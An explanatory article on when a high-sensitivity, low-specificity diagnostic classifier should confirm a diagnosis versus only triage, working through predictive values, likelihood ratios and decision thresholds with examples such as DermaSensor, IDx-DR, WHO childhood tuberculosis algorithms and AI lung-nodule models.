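# When a high-sensitivity, low-specificity diagnostic classifier should confirm a diagnosis and when it should only triage

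## Error rates, predictive values and the choice between confirming and triaging

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes data about a patient, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a positive or negative result for a given disease. Some classifiers in medical use catch nearly everyone who has the disease but also flag many people who do not. When such a classifier flags a patient, the clinic can start treatment based on that result or first check it with a biopsy, a second scan or a specialist's opinion. When the result is negative, the clinic can send the patient home or have a clinician check first.

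Whether the classifier should confirm a diagnosis or only triage depends on how often its results are right among the people the clinic tests. Calculating this takes the two accuracy figures that studies usually report, sensitivity and specificity, plus the prevalence of the condition among those people.

### From error rates to predictive values

Researchers count a classifier's errors by comparing its results with a reference standard, which Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, define as the best available method for establishing whether the disease is present. For a suspicious mole, this is usually a biopsy. The best available method can still be wrong, and Cohen and colleagues reserve the term "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors.

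Each result falls into one of four groups when compared with the reference standard. A person with the disease is a true positive if the classifier flags them and a false negative, or miss, if it does not. A person without the disease is a false positive if the classifier flags them and a true negative if it does not. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of the tested group that has the disease.

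Suppose a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity is run on 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, a prevalence of 10%. It flags 95 of the 100 and misses 5. Of the 900 healthy people, it flags 270 and classifies 630 as negative. Of the 365 people with a positive result, 95 are ill, so the positive predictive value, the probability that a positive result is right in this group, is 26%. Of the 635 people with a negative result, 630 are healthy, so the negative predictive value, the probability that a negative result is right, is 99.2%.

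So the classifier flags 95% of people who have the disease, but only 26% of the people it flags have it, which makes almost three in four flags false alarms. People confuse these two percentages. Habibzadeh (2025) argues in *Diagnostic tests performance indices* that most clinicians misinterpret sensitivity and specificity, understandably, because a doctor with a result in hand wants the predictive value.

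The same classifier gives very different predictive values depending on how common the disease is in the group tested. The counts below are averages per 1,000 people, so some of them include fractions.

| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 9.5 | 95 | 475 |
| False negatives (misses) | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| False positives | 297 | 270 | 150 |
| True negatives | 693 | 630 | 350 |
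| Share of all people flagged | 30.7% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 3% | 26% | 76% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 99.2% | 93% |

At 1% prevalence, the classifier produces about 31 false alarms for every case it finds. The share of people flagged, which the University of Florida's *Understanding Key Classification Metrics* lists as the "flag rate", hardly differs between the first two columns because most of the people flagged in both are healthy. A clinic that tracked only the number of flags could easily miss that prevalence in the group it was testing was a tenth of what it expected.

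The general formula for the positive predictive value is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

and the one for the negative predictive value is

NPV = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) / [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence].

When prevalence is low, the false-positive term dominates the first formula. *Optimization of Case Definitions for Sensitivity as a Preventive Strategy*, a modelling paper on rapid HIV tests, points out that even perfect sensitivity does not guarantee a good positive predictive value in that situation. For the example classifier at 1% prevalence, raising sensitivity from 95% to 100% increases the positive predictive value from 3.1% to only 3.3%. Raising specificity from 70% to 99% instead increases it to 49%.

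A high negative predictive value also needs careful interpretation, because it can largely reflect low prevalence. At 1% prevalence, a negative result is right 99.9% of the time, but 99% of the group was healthy before testing. At 50% prevalence, the figure is only 93%, but the classifier contributes far more because a negative result lowers the chance of disease from one in two to one in fifteen. The classifier misses 5% of sick people in both groups.

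### Likelihood ratios and the probability before the test

A likelihood ratio measures the evidence a test result adds, separately from how likely the disease was before the test. It is the factor by which the result multiplies the odds of disease, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. For a positive result, the ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which for the example classifier is 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2. For a negative result, it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is 0.05 / 0.70, or about 0.07.

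At 10% prevalence, the odds before the test are 1 to 9, or 0.11. A positive result multiplies them by 3.2 to give 0.35, or a probability of 26%. A negative result multiplies them by 0.07 (a division by 14), which leaves a probability of 0.8%. The negative result therefore changes the odds much more than the positive one. Higher sensitivity would do little to strengthen a positive result, because at 70% specificity even a classifier that caught every case would multiply the odds by only 3.3.

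The starting odds apply to an individual as well as to a group. *Likelihood ratios* gives the example of glaucoma, which affects about 2.5% of people over 40 in southern India. Someone of that age who walks into a general eye clinic there has a 2.5% chance of having it before any history or examination. A flag from the example classifier would raise that to about 7.5%. Symptoms, age or an earlier test put the person in a different group, with different odds. Habibzadeh uses the example of a blood test for prostate cancer with 72% sensitivity and 93% specificity. In an 80-year-old man, for whom he assumes an 80% chance of cancer before the test, a positive result raises the probability to about 98%. In a 25-year-old, for whom he assumes 0.5%, the same result raises it to less than 5%.

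Clinics seldom know their prevalence exactly, and for the example classifier this affects the positive predictive value much more than the negative. Suppose a clinic believes that 10% of its patients have the disease, but the true figure is somewhere between 5% and 15%. The positive predictive value could then be anything from 14% to 36%, while the negative predictive value stays between 98.8% and 99.6%. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* treats uncertain prevalence as the main source of doubt and takes sensitivity and specificity as reliably known.

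The table above assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group, so its right-hand column probably overstates the test's performance slightly. Cohen and colleagues state that a test's accuracy varies with the setting, the mix of patients and the tests they have already had. A study that compares severe cases with healthy volunteers tends to overstate accuracy. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies, in which specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, while sensitivity barely changed. If specificity fell to 60% in the group where half the people are ill, the positive predictive value there would be 70% instead of 76%.

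### The operating point

Most classifiers compute a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which it counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more people with the disease but also flags more people without it, and a higher one does the reverse. The chosen cut-off, called the operating point, determines the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the two together for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly picked person with the disease scores higher than a randomly picked person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect separation.

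DermaSensor, a handheld device for checking suspicious spots on the skin, shows how much sensitivity and specificity can change with the cut-off. It shines white light on a spot, and its software compares the light that scatters back with patterns typical of skin cancer. It displays "Monitor" for a negative result or "Investigate Further" with a score from 1 to 10 for a positive one. Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device for triage*, tested it in dermatology clinics on spots that patients had noticed themselves. Dermatology Times' *DermaSensor Increases Confidence and Accuracy in Melanoma Detection* (2025) reports the results for the 150 patients. At the built-in cut-off, sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 9.4%. When the researchers counted only scores of 7 to 10 as positive, sensitivity fell to 86.4%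 and specificity rose to 67.2%.

The device, the patients and the scores were the same in both cases, so "modest specificity" describes an operating point, and someone who objects to a classifier's false alarms may only be objecting to its cut-off. However, the area under the curve in that study was 0.79, and the higher cut-off gained specificity at the expense of missing about one in seven of the lesions it should have caught. Changing the cut-off only moves the classifier along its curve, and raising sensitivity and specificity together takes a better model or better data. Cohen and colleagues also warn that researchers who pick the best-looking cut-off after seeing the results tend to report accuracy that later studies fail to reproduce, especially when the original study is small.

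Dermatology Times also reports that the study's dermatologists considered 59.5% of the false positives high-risk and treated or actively managed them. Those flags were wrong about the target cancers, but some were plainly still useful. The false-positive count depends on which conditions the study targeted, and a clinic may care about a wider set.

A larger study supported the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) authorization of the device in January 2024. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery*, 30 primary care doctors enrolled 1,579 lesions that they thought suspicious, and every lesion was biopsied. Pathologists found 224 (14%) to be high-risk. The device had 95.5% sensitivity and 20.7% specificity, and it gave 1,288 positive results. These figures imply that about 214 of the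 positive results (17%) were correct.

A positive result from DermaSensor thus raised the chance of cancer only from 14% to 17%. A negative result had a larger effect. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* gives the negative predictive value as 96.6%, so the chance of cancer fell from 14% to a little over 3%. DermaSensor's negative result is still weaker evidence than the example classifier's, because it multiplies the odds of disease by about 0.22 rather than 0.07. The two sensitivities are almost identical, so the difference comes from specificity. A highly sensitive test is good for ruling disease out, as textbooks and Habibzadeh's overview teach, but a negative result is much less reassuring when the classifier calls only a fifth of healthy people negative than when it calls 70% of them negative.

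A plain "positive" can also group together cases with very different risks. Of the 202 lesions that DermaSensor flagged with its lowest score, a 1, only 13 (6.4%) were high-risk, less than half the rate in the study as a whole. A doctor who saw only "Investigate Further" could not have known that the flag came with a below-average chance of cancer.

### Confirming, clearing, triaging and deferring

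Clinics can use a classifier's result in several ways, and each exposes a different set of patients to the classifier's errors. Confirming means accepting a positive result as the diagnosis and starting treatment based on it. Clearing means accepting a negative result without a clinician's review. Triaging means using a result only to decide who gets the next test or reader, or how soon. Deferring means passing a case to a clinician or a further test instead of accepting the classifier's result, for example because the image is blurred or the score is close to the cut-off.

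In the group of 1,000 with 10% prevalence, a clinic that confirmed every positive and cleared every negative would need no clinicians to review the results, but it would treat 270 healthy people and send 5 sick people home. If it triaged the positives and still cleared the negatives, clinicians would examine 365 people instead of 1,000. Most of the 270 healthy people would then avoid treatment, though they would face some worry and a further test, and the 5 sick people would still be sent home. A more cautious clinic could have clinicians examine all 1,000 and use the classifier only to set the order. This would save no clinician time, and the 5 sick people would wait at the back of the queue, but clinicians would eventually examine them.

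Evidence that supports one of these policies may be irrelevant to another. Whether a positive result can confirm the diagnosis depends on the positive predictive value. Whether even 76% is enough depends on the action threshold, the probability of disease above which treatment does more good than harm on average. Whether a negative result can clear a patient depends on how many cases the classifier misses and what happens to a patient whose disease goes unnoticed for another year. For triage, a positive result can be less reliable, provided that the next test is good and the clinic has the capacity to carry it out.

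The literature on medical tests also uses "triage" in a looser sense. Cohen and colleagues apply it to any test used before an existing one because it is cheaper or less burdensome. Their example is a decision rule for knee injuries that would send only patients with a positive result for an X-ray, while the rest would stop there. If a classifier is used this way and no clinician reviews the patients who stop, the clinic is clearing patients on a negative result, even if it calls the policy triage. This matters for safety because a paper that describes its classifier as "only a triage tool" may be proposing to send people home based on the classifier's result alone.

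The FDA allows doctors who are not dermatologists to use DermaSensor on lesions they already find suspicious, to help decide whether to refer the patient, but not to confirm a diagnosis. The agency accepted a specificity of 20.7%, reasoning that a missed cancer, especially melanoma, is much more dangerous than a needless referral, and that the device is only one input to the doctor's decision. That reasoning depends on a false positive leading to a dermatologist visit rather than straight to surgery. A "Monitor" result does not rule out cancer on its own, so the doctor still weighs it against the rest of the examination. The FDA's file suggests that this is wise, since the negative agreement between repeat scans of the same lesions was only 46%.

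Other policies treat only one of the classifier's two results as final. IDx-DR reads photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that diabetes causes. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), it returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months, and it had 87.3% sensitivity and 89.5% specificity in a trial with more than 900 adults. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* describes it as the first device with US authorization to give a screening decision that no clinician needs to interpret. A negative result clears the patient for a year, but a positive result only triages the patient to further diagnostic evaluation and then, possibly, treatment. People often call the device autonomous, which is accurate only for the screening decision and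 would be misleading if applied to the diagnosis.

A recent skin cancer pathway at two hospital sites splits the results in much the same way. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports on 8,391 patients whose images went to a classifier. The classifier could discharge benign cases without a clinician, while a dermatologist assessed high-risk cases remotely. The software marked 37% of cases for discharge at one site and 32% at the other. After exclusions, 31% and 25% were actually discharged this way. The excluded cases presumably went to a clinician, which would make them deferrals. A clinic could build such deferrals into the score by setting two cut-offs and sending the cases between them to a clinician. Neither site treated a positive result as a diagnosis of cancer, and the remote dermatologists discharged roughly another quarter of the patients.

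## When a positive result is strong enough to act on

Starting treatment on a positive result makes sense only if enough of the people who test positive have the disease. A classifier's specificity limits how large that share can be, and better sensitivity barely raises that limit. The share needed to justify treatment depends on the treatment and on whether the clinic has a better test available.

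### The ceiling that specificity sets

Because sensitivity cannot exceed 1, the likelihood ratio of a positive result cannot exceed 1 / (1 − specificity). The example classifier's ratio is 3.2, close to its maximum of 3.3. If it caught every case, its positive predictive value at 10% prevalence would rise only from 26% to 27%.

For a positive result to be right 90% of the time, the odds of illness after the test must be 9 to 1. With this classifier, the odds before the test must then be about 2.8 to 1, which is a prevalence of 74%. Few clinics see groups in which three in four people are ill, and those that do already have good reason to suspect illness before using a classifier. To reach 90% at a prevalence of 10%, the classifier would need a specificity of about 98.8%. Of 1,000 people tested, it would then flag about 11 of the 900 who are healthy, instead of 270.

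Low specificity severely limits how much a positive result can raise the odds of disease. DermaSensor's specificity is 20.7%, so a positive result, treated simply as positive, can multiply the odds of cancer by at most 1.26. *The Accuracy of the Uganda National Tuberculosis and Leprosy Program diagnostic algorithm* reports a similar result for a set of rules for deciding which children to treat for tuberculosis. In records of 699 children in Kampala, the rules had 97.9% sensitivity but 25.9% specificity, so a positive result multiplied the odds of tuberculosis by only 1.3.

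The likelihood ratio of a negative result is also limited, since it cannot fall below 1 − sensitivity, or 0.05 for the example classifier. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer adapted from a 1986 article by Sox, plots how the false-positive rate and sensitivity affect the probability of disease after a test. Changing the false-positive rate greatly changes the probability after a positive result but hardly affects it after a negative one. Sensitivity has a large effect after a negative result, especially when the disease was likely before the test, and little effect after a positive one.

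### Where "sensitive tests rule out, specific tests rule in" fails

Those curves are the basis of the teaching rule that a sensitive test rules disease out and a specific test rules it in. The rule is fine as a first approximation, but high specificity alone does not make a positive result strong, just as high sensitivity alone does not make DermaSensor's negative result strong.

The primer lists 13 studies of CT scans for detecting whether lung cancer has spread to the middle of the chest. In one, the scan had 95% sensitivity and 68% specificity, almost the same as the example classifier, and its positive likelihood ratio was 3.0. In another, specificity was 86% but sensitivity was only 51%, so the ratio was just 3.6. A third study, with 89% specificity and 85% sensitivity, had a ratio of 7.7. A test that flagged a random 5% of people would be 95% specific, but a positive result would not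 make disease any more likely.

The rule also doesn't account for the probability of disease before the test. The primer's example is an exercise test for coronary artery disease, with 70% sensitivity and 85% specificity, in a man whose chest pain is so typical that he has a 90% chance of the disease. A negative result lowers that chance to 76%, and most doctors would treat him anyway. A negative result from the example classifier is much stronger evidence, but it would still leave him with a 39% chance, which is too high to rule out the disease.

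There is also no fixed probability at which a disease counts as ruled in. The primer describes patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung who cannot have the definitive scan because they are allergic to the contrast agent. Many doctors say they would start blood thinners if the chance of a clot was as low as 5 to 10%. For those doctors, a positive result that is right 26% of the time is more than enough to start treatment.

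### The action threshold

Doctors deciding whether to treat after a positive result weigh the benefit of treating a sick patient against the harm of treating a healthy one. The benefit, B, is how much better off treatment leaves someone who has the disease, and the harm, H, is how much worse off it leaves someone who doesn't. Both are measured in the same units, which could be months of life, money or anything else the patient cares about.

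If a patient has probability p of disease, treatment brings an average gain of pB and an average loss of (1 − p)H. Treating is better than not treating when

pB > (1 − p)H,

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is 50% when benefit and harm are equal, and it falls as the benefit grows relative to the harm. The primer suggests it may be below 10% for antibiotics against pneumonia, which implies a benefit more than nine times the harm. The doctors who would treat a suspected lung clot at a probability of 5 to 10% are acting as if the benefit were 9 to 19 times the harm.

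Treated patients can still do badly, and forgetting this makes it easy to get B, the benefit of treating a sick person, wrong. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which the harm is 95 for a sick person left untreated, 15 for a sick person treated, 5 for a healthy person treated and 0 for a healthy person left alone. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

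If B = 3 and H = 1 for the example classifier, the action threshold is 25%. At 10% prevalence, a positive result means a 26% chance of disease, just above the threshold, so a clinic with no other test should treat. Treating the 365 people with positive results gains 3 units for each of the 95 who are ill and loses 1 for each of the 270 who are not, a net gain of only 15 units. If the prevalence were below about 9.5%, treating everyone who tests positive would produce a net loss.

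The 26% is also an average, and it is so close to the 25% threshold that some people who score just above the cut-off almost certainly have a probability below that threshold. A doctor who can see the score and knows the probability it corresponds to can leave those patients untreated.

B and H also determine where the cut-off should be. The primer's formula puts the best cut-off at the point on the ROC curve where the slope equals (1 − prevalence) / prevalence × H / B. At 10% prevalence in the example, the slope is 9 × 1/3, or 3, so the clinic should keep lowering the cut-off as long as each extra percentage point of healthy people flagged adds at least three points of sensitivity. At 50% prevalence, a third of a point is enough. A cut-off that a manufacturer fixed for a screening programme can therefore be badly wrong for a hospital ward, even if the classifier ranks patients equally well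 in both places.

### When a further test is worth doing

A clinic with a better test can use it before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, and the further test is worth doing only between them. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the testing threshold and treat if it is above the test-treatment threshold, in both cases without further testing.

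Both thresholds come from comparing average gains. Suppose the further test has sensitivity s and specificity c, and that doing it costs every patient a harm T, such as pain, delay or the risk of complications. For a patient with probability p of disease, the average gains are:

- no treatment and no test: 0
- treatment at once: pB − (1 − p)H
- the further test, then treatment if it is positive: psB − (1 − p)(1 − c)H − T

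Setting the gain from testing equal to zero gives the testing threshold:

[(1 − c)H + T] / [sB + (1 − c)H].

Setting it equal to the gain from treating at once gives the test-treatment threshold:

[cH − T] / [(1 − s)B + cH].

Suppose B = 3 and H = 1, as before, and the further test has 90% sensitivity, 98% specificity and a harm of 0.02. The testing threshold is then 0.04 / 2.72, or about 1.5%, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.96 / 1.28, or 75%. At 10% prevalence, a negative result from the classifier leaves a 0.8% chance of disease, which is below the testing threshold, so the doctor should stop. A positive result gives a 26% chance, which is between the two thresholds, so the doctor should test. If the further test is as accurate in flagged patients as in others, testing the 365 flagged people gains about 244 units, compared with 15 for treating them all.

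The right response to each result changes with prevalence:

| Prevalence | Classifier's result | Probability of disease | If the further test is available | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Positive | 3% | Test | Do not treat |
| 1% | Negative | 0.07% | Stop | Do not treat |
| 10% | Positive | 26% | Test | Treat |
| 10% | Negative | 0.8% | Stop | Do not treat |
| 50% | Positive | 76% | Treat | Treat |
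| 50% | Negative | 7% | Test | Do not treat |

At 10% prevalence, the classifier can clear patients, but it cannot confirm a diagnosis when the further test is available. At 50% prevalence, a positive result means a 76% probability of disease, which is just enough to confirm the diagnosis, but a negative result can no longer clear anyone. A lower specificity could reduce the 76% to 70%, and patients with positive results would then need the further test as well.

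When prevalence is between about 17% and 49%, the patient's probability of disease stays in the testing range whether the result is positive or negative. Everyone gets the further test, so running the classifier changes nothing except perhaps the order in which patients are tested. According to the primer, a doctor should order a test only if its result could move the patient across a threshold. The classifier's result can't do that in this range, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

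The testing range shrinks as the further test becomes more harmful. With a harm of 0.5 instead of 0.02, as a risky biopsy might have, the range runs from 19% to 37.5%. When the harm reaches 0.66, the two thresholds meet at 25%. At higher levels of harm, the test is too dangerous or expensive to be worth doing, and the doctor uses the single action threshold, as if there were no test.

### Childhood tuberculosis: treating on a weak positive

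In 2022, the World Health Organization (WHO) in effect applied this reasoning to children with suspected tuberculosis of the lungs. It endorsed two scoring systems, called treatment-decision algorithms, that let health workers start treatment without laboratory confirmation. WHO's *Treatment decision algorithms for the diagnosis of pulmonary TB in children* makes this a conditional recommendation based on very low certainty of evidence, valid for 24 months until a review of new evidence. WHO asks health workers to seek laboratory confirmation whenever possible.

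The laboratory test misses many children with tuberculosis because young children have few bacteria in their lungs and struggle to cough up sputum. Vaezipour, Fritschi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Accurate Point-of-Care Tests for Tuberculosis in Children*, cite a meta-analysis in which Xpert MTB/RIF, a rapid test for the bacterium's DNA, had 65% sensitivity and 99% specificity on children's sputum. A positive result is close to proof, but a child who had a 50% chance of tuberculosis before a negative result still has a 26% chance after it. With B = 3, H = 1 and a testing harm of 0.02, replacing the 90%-sensitive test with this one lowers the test-treatment threshold from 75% to 48%. If untreated disease is more dangerous than these values imply, the threshold drops further.

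The algorithms therefore use Xpert only to rule tuberculosis in. A child with a positive laboratory result starts treatment, and so does a child who has been in close contact with someone with tuberculosis. For the rest, a health worker adds up points for symptoms and signs, such as weight loss or a long fever, and treats if the total is above 10. Algorithm A also includes points for chest X-ray findings, while algorithm B is for clinics without X-ray. Children at lower risk of rapid decline enter the process only if they are still unwell after one to two weeks.

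In *Development of treatment-decision algorithms for children evaluated for pulmonary tuberculosis*, Gunasekera, Marcy and colleagues (2023) derived the scores from data on 4,718 children in 12 countries. An expert panel chose a sensitivity target of 85% to balance missed disease against overtreatment. At that target, the score with X-ray had 86% sensitivity and 37% specificity, and the score without X-ray had 84% sensitivity and 30% specificity. The area under the ROC curve was 0.71 for the model with X-ray and 0.65 for the model without, so neither would have been a strong test at any cut-off.

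In *Diagnostic accuracy of the WHO tuberculosis treatment decision algorithms for children*, Olbrich, Larsson and colleagues (2025) tested both algorithms on 1,886 children from four studies that were not used to develop them. Algorithm A had 84.3% sensitivity and 50.6% specificity, and algorithm B had 90.6% and 30.8%. Their positive likelihood ratios are about 1.7 and 1.3, well below the example classifier's 3.2. Algorithm A would have led to treatment for 542 children without tuberculosis, 29% of the whole group, and would have missed 138 with it. Among the children the researchers judged unlikely to have tuberculosis, 52% would have started treatment under algorithm A even though their own clinicians had not treated them.

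These figures depend on an uncertain reference standard. Of the 953 children counted as having tuberculosis, only 281 had laboratory confirmation. Clinicians had diagnosed the other 672 partly from the same symptoms and X-ray findings that the algorithms score, which could make the algorithms look more accurate than they are. The researchers also left out the waiting step because the original studies had not recorded enough data to reconstruct it.

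Both Gunasekera and colleagues and Olbrich and colleagues agree that the algorithms lead to overtreatment. Gunasekera and colleagues think the trade-off is reasonable because missed tuberculosis has severe consequences, while serious drug reactions are rare in young children. They cite modelling in which more than 96% of children who died of tuberculosis had received no treatment for it. Olbrich and colleagues say that doctors generally accept some overtreatment for these reasons, but call the low specificity concerning. Healthy children take several drugs for months, and a child whose cough has another cause may wait longer for the right diagnosis.

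Treating every child who tests positive is worthwhile only if the benefit to a sick child (B) divided by the harm to a healthy one (H) is greater than the number of healthy children treated for each sick one. That number falls as prevalence rises. About half the children in Olbrich and colleagues' data had tuberculosis, most of them in large hospitals, and the positive predictive value of algorithm A was 63%. At that value, treatment is worthwhile even if B is only 0.6 times H.

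Primary health centres, where WHO most wants the algorithms used, see a very different group of children. *Integrated treatment-decision algorithms for childhood TB* (Gaeddert, Jaganath and colleagues, 2026) modelled their use in Uganda, assuming that 3% of children with suspicious symptoms at these centres have tuberculosis. In the model, only 5.5 to 6.4% of positive results were correct, so acting on them would mean treating 15 to 17 children without tuberculosis for each child who has it. To justify that, the benefit of treating a child with tuberculosis would have to be at least 15 to 17 times the harm of treating one without it. That is plausible for a malnourished baby, but much less so for a sturdy eight-year-old with a lingering cough.

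Overtreatment also costs money. In the model, treating healthy children cost between 1.4 and 1.6 million international dollars for every 10,000 children assessed, while treating children who had tuberculosis made up only about 5% of total costs at primary health centres. Uganda's total tuberculosis funding in 2023 was 32 million dollars. Better specificity partly pays for itself by reducing overtreatment. Adding a mobile X-ray van to clinics that already tested stool samples raised the cost of diagnosis by about 102,000 international dollars and cut the cost of overtreatment by about 163,000.

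Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, takes the other side and urges governments to adopt the algorithms. MSF (2025) reports that when it used them for 1,846 children in five African countries, the share who could start treatment roughly doubled. MSF does not say in its announcement how many of the additional children had tuberculosis. A test with a very low positive predictive value would also increase the number of children treated, so the doubling alone does not show which side is right. It does show that health workers in hard conditions can use the scores.

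The argument for tolerating overtreatment can also justify treating children who test negative, which its supporters don't seem to intend. In Olbrich and colleagues' data, a child with a negative result from algorithm A still had about a 25% chance of tuberculosis. If the benefit of treatment is more than three times the harm, the action threshold is below 25%, and doctors in those hospitals should have treated every child regardless of the score.

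If a child is not very ill, waiting can provide more information before treatment. *Pediatric Tuberculosis*, a review of clinical practice, recommends seeing such children again after two to three weeks when the diagnosis is uncertain, partly to avoid overtreatment. In the Ugandan model, lower-risk children waited two weeks and left the process if they recovered, while health workers assessed high-risk children at once. Specificity was 86 to 88% for the children who waited and 30 to 39% for those assessed at once, but sensitivity was lower for the children who waited, at 71 to 79% compared with 87 to 97%. These numbers rest partly on expert opinion about how many children recover within two weeks. Even so, waiting looks like the closest thing a rural clinic has to a good further test, and it is least dangerous for the lower-risk children who are asked to wait.

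Shorter treatment would also help by reducing H. WHO's *Treatment shortening in children and adolescents with non-severe TB* recommends four months of drugs instead of six for milder disease. *Validation of treatment decision algorithms for childhood tuberculosis at district healthcare levels* (Orne-Gliemann, Roucher and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Mozambique and Zambia that should give better evidence on the algorithms because it randomises groups of patients rather than relying on old records.

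### Lung nodules: a stronger positive that should not lead straight to treatment

A positive result from an AI model that assesses lung nodules on chest CT scans is much stronger evidence of disease than a positive result from the tuberculosis scores, yet researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion about these models. AuntMinnie's *AI detects lung cancer nodules well but shows low specificity* describes a June 2026 meta-analysis by Asmara and colleagues of 21 studies covering 7,454 nodules. Pooled sensitivity was 88% and specificity was 75%. A positive result multiplied the odds of cancer by 3.55, and a negative result multiplied them by 0.16. Asmara and colleagues concluded that the models may help rule out cancer, but that their "moderate specificity limits their use for definitive classification".

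So a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 1.7 can be enough to start months of treatment in a child, even though one with a ratio of 3.55 is not enough to establish cancer in an adult. The threshold is higher for lung cancer because treatment often means surgery or radiotherapy, which makes H large, and because doctors have good further tests. The studies in the meta-analysis checked the models against pathology or at least two years of follow-up, and a clinic can likewise check a positive result with a biopsy or a repeat scan.

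Whether those likelihood ratios support using the test only to rule out cancer depends on the prevalence, which ranged from 5.7% to 91.5% in the 21 studies. At the low end, a negative result leaves a 1% chance of cancer and a positive result an 18% chance, which supports that use. At the high end, a negative result leaves a 63% chance, which is too high to send the patient home. A positive result there means a 97% chance, which may be enough to act on, depending on the treatment.

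The pooled figures may not hold in a particular hospital, because results varied widely between the algorithms. The Radiological Society of North America reports a similar problem in a study by Li and colleagues, who tested eight lung cancer prediction models on nine groups of patients. These included people whose nodules were found through screening, found by chance, or suspicious enough for a biopsy. The models generalized poorly to settings unlike those that supplied their training data. A hospital that wants to use the thresholds needs likelihood ratios from patients like its own.

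### Putting numbers on benefit and harm

The obvious objection is that nobody knows B and H. For example, nobody can say how many months of unnecessary drugs are as bad as one missed case of tuberculosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues concede in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that doctors have not used the threshold model much, because its thresholds often look implausible beside the ones doctors follow in practice. They suggest several reasons for this mismatch, including that people do not always maximise average outcomes and may care more about avoiding regret, and that the original model did not explicitly account for what the individual patient values.

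A clinic that treats everyone with a positive result at 10% prevalence is acting as if the benefit were at least 2.8 times the harm, even if nobody chose that ratio. The experts who chose 85% sensitivity for the tuberculosis scores made a similar judgement without stating a ratio. Gunasekera and colleagues call for research on how the consequences of the two errors compare at different prevalences, which could inform the cut-off in later versions of the scores.

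Rough estimates are also often good enough. Suppose the example classifier gives a positive result at 10% prevalence, and the further test is the same as before, with a harm of 0.02 times H. Testing is then the best choice for any B between about 0.15 and 27 times H, a range that covers most disagreements. The decision to stop after a negative result depends more on B, and is right only if B is below about 5.6 times H. Above that, even a 0.8% chance of disease justifies the further test. If there is no further test, treating after a positive result is the better choice only if B is above 2.8 times H. Precise values matter most where the clinic has no better test to use next, as in childhood tuberculosis.

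Doctors can also ask the patient how much each possible outcome is worth to them. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes a man with chronic pancreatitis whose surgeons did not want to operate because of a 5% risk of death. He expected to live another 20 years and said that 20 years in pain were worth 12 without it. Surgery had a 60% chance of relieving the pain. The primer's calculation gave surgery a value of 16.8 healthy years, compared with 12 without surgery, and this persuaded the surgeons. The 16.8 figure appears to leave out the risk of death, but including it still gives 16 years.

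Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's preferences in the threshold for acting. They define the harm of treatment as the chance that it causes a serious complication, multiplied by how much the patient minds that complication compared with the consequences of the disease. They define the benefit as the chance that untreated disease does serious damage, multiplied by the share of that damage that treatment prevents. The action threshold is the harm divided by the benefit.

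Suppose a drug causes a serious complication in 1% of people and halves a 20% risk of serious damage from the disease. A patient who considers the complication and the damage equally bad has a threshold of 0.01 / 0.10, or 10%. For a patient who considers the complication three times as bad as the damage, the threshold is 30%. If both get a positive result from the example classifier at 10% prevalence, and there is no further test, the doctor should treat the first patient but not the second.

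## Using the classifier as the first of two tests

At 10% prevalence, a flag from the example classifier is a reason to test again before treating, provided the clinic has a good further test. The accuracy that matters to patients is then that of the whole sequence of tests, which often can't be worked out from the accuracy of each test alone.

### Three roles for a new test

*Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) classifies new tests by their role relative to existing tests. A replacement is used instead of an existing test. A triage test is used before the existing test, and only patients with a certain triage result go on to have the existing test. An add-on is used after the existing tests, often for only some patients.

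To justify replacing an old test with a new one, researchers have to compare both against the same reference standard, preferably in the same patients. If doing both tests on one person would be too invasive, they can randomise patients to one or the other. They can also save effort by checking only some results against the reference standard. Bossuyt and colleagues describe a study that compared self-collected swabs for human papillomavirus with Pap smears and gave the reference examination only to women who tested positive on at least one. Because the researchers did not examine women who were negative on both, they could not calculate either test's sensitivity, but they could still tell which test found more disease and which raised more false alarms.

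A triage test can be less accurate than the test that follows it if it is cheaper or easier. For example, a patient with a suspected clot in the lung may not need a CT scan if the probability of a clot was already low and a D-dimer blood test is negative. Researchers evaluating a triage test need to know how many cases it misses that the existing test would have found, and how many people it spares from the existing test. They can give both tests to everyone and then apply the reference standard only to people who are negative on the triage test but positive on the existing one.

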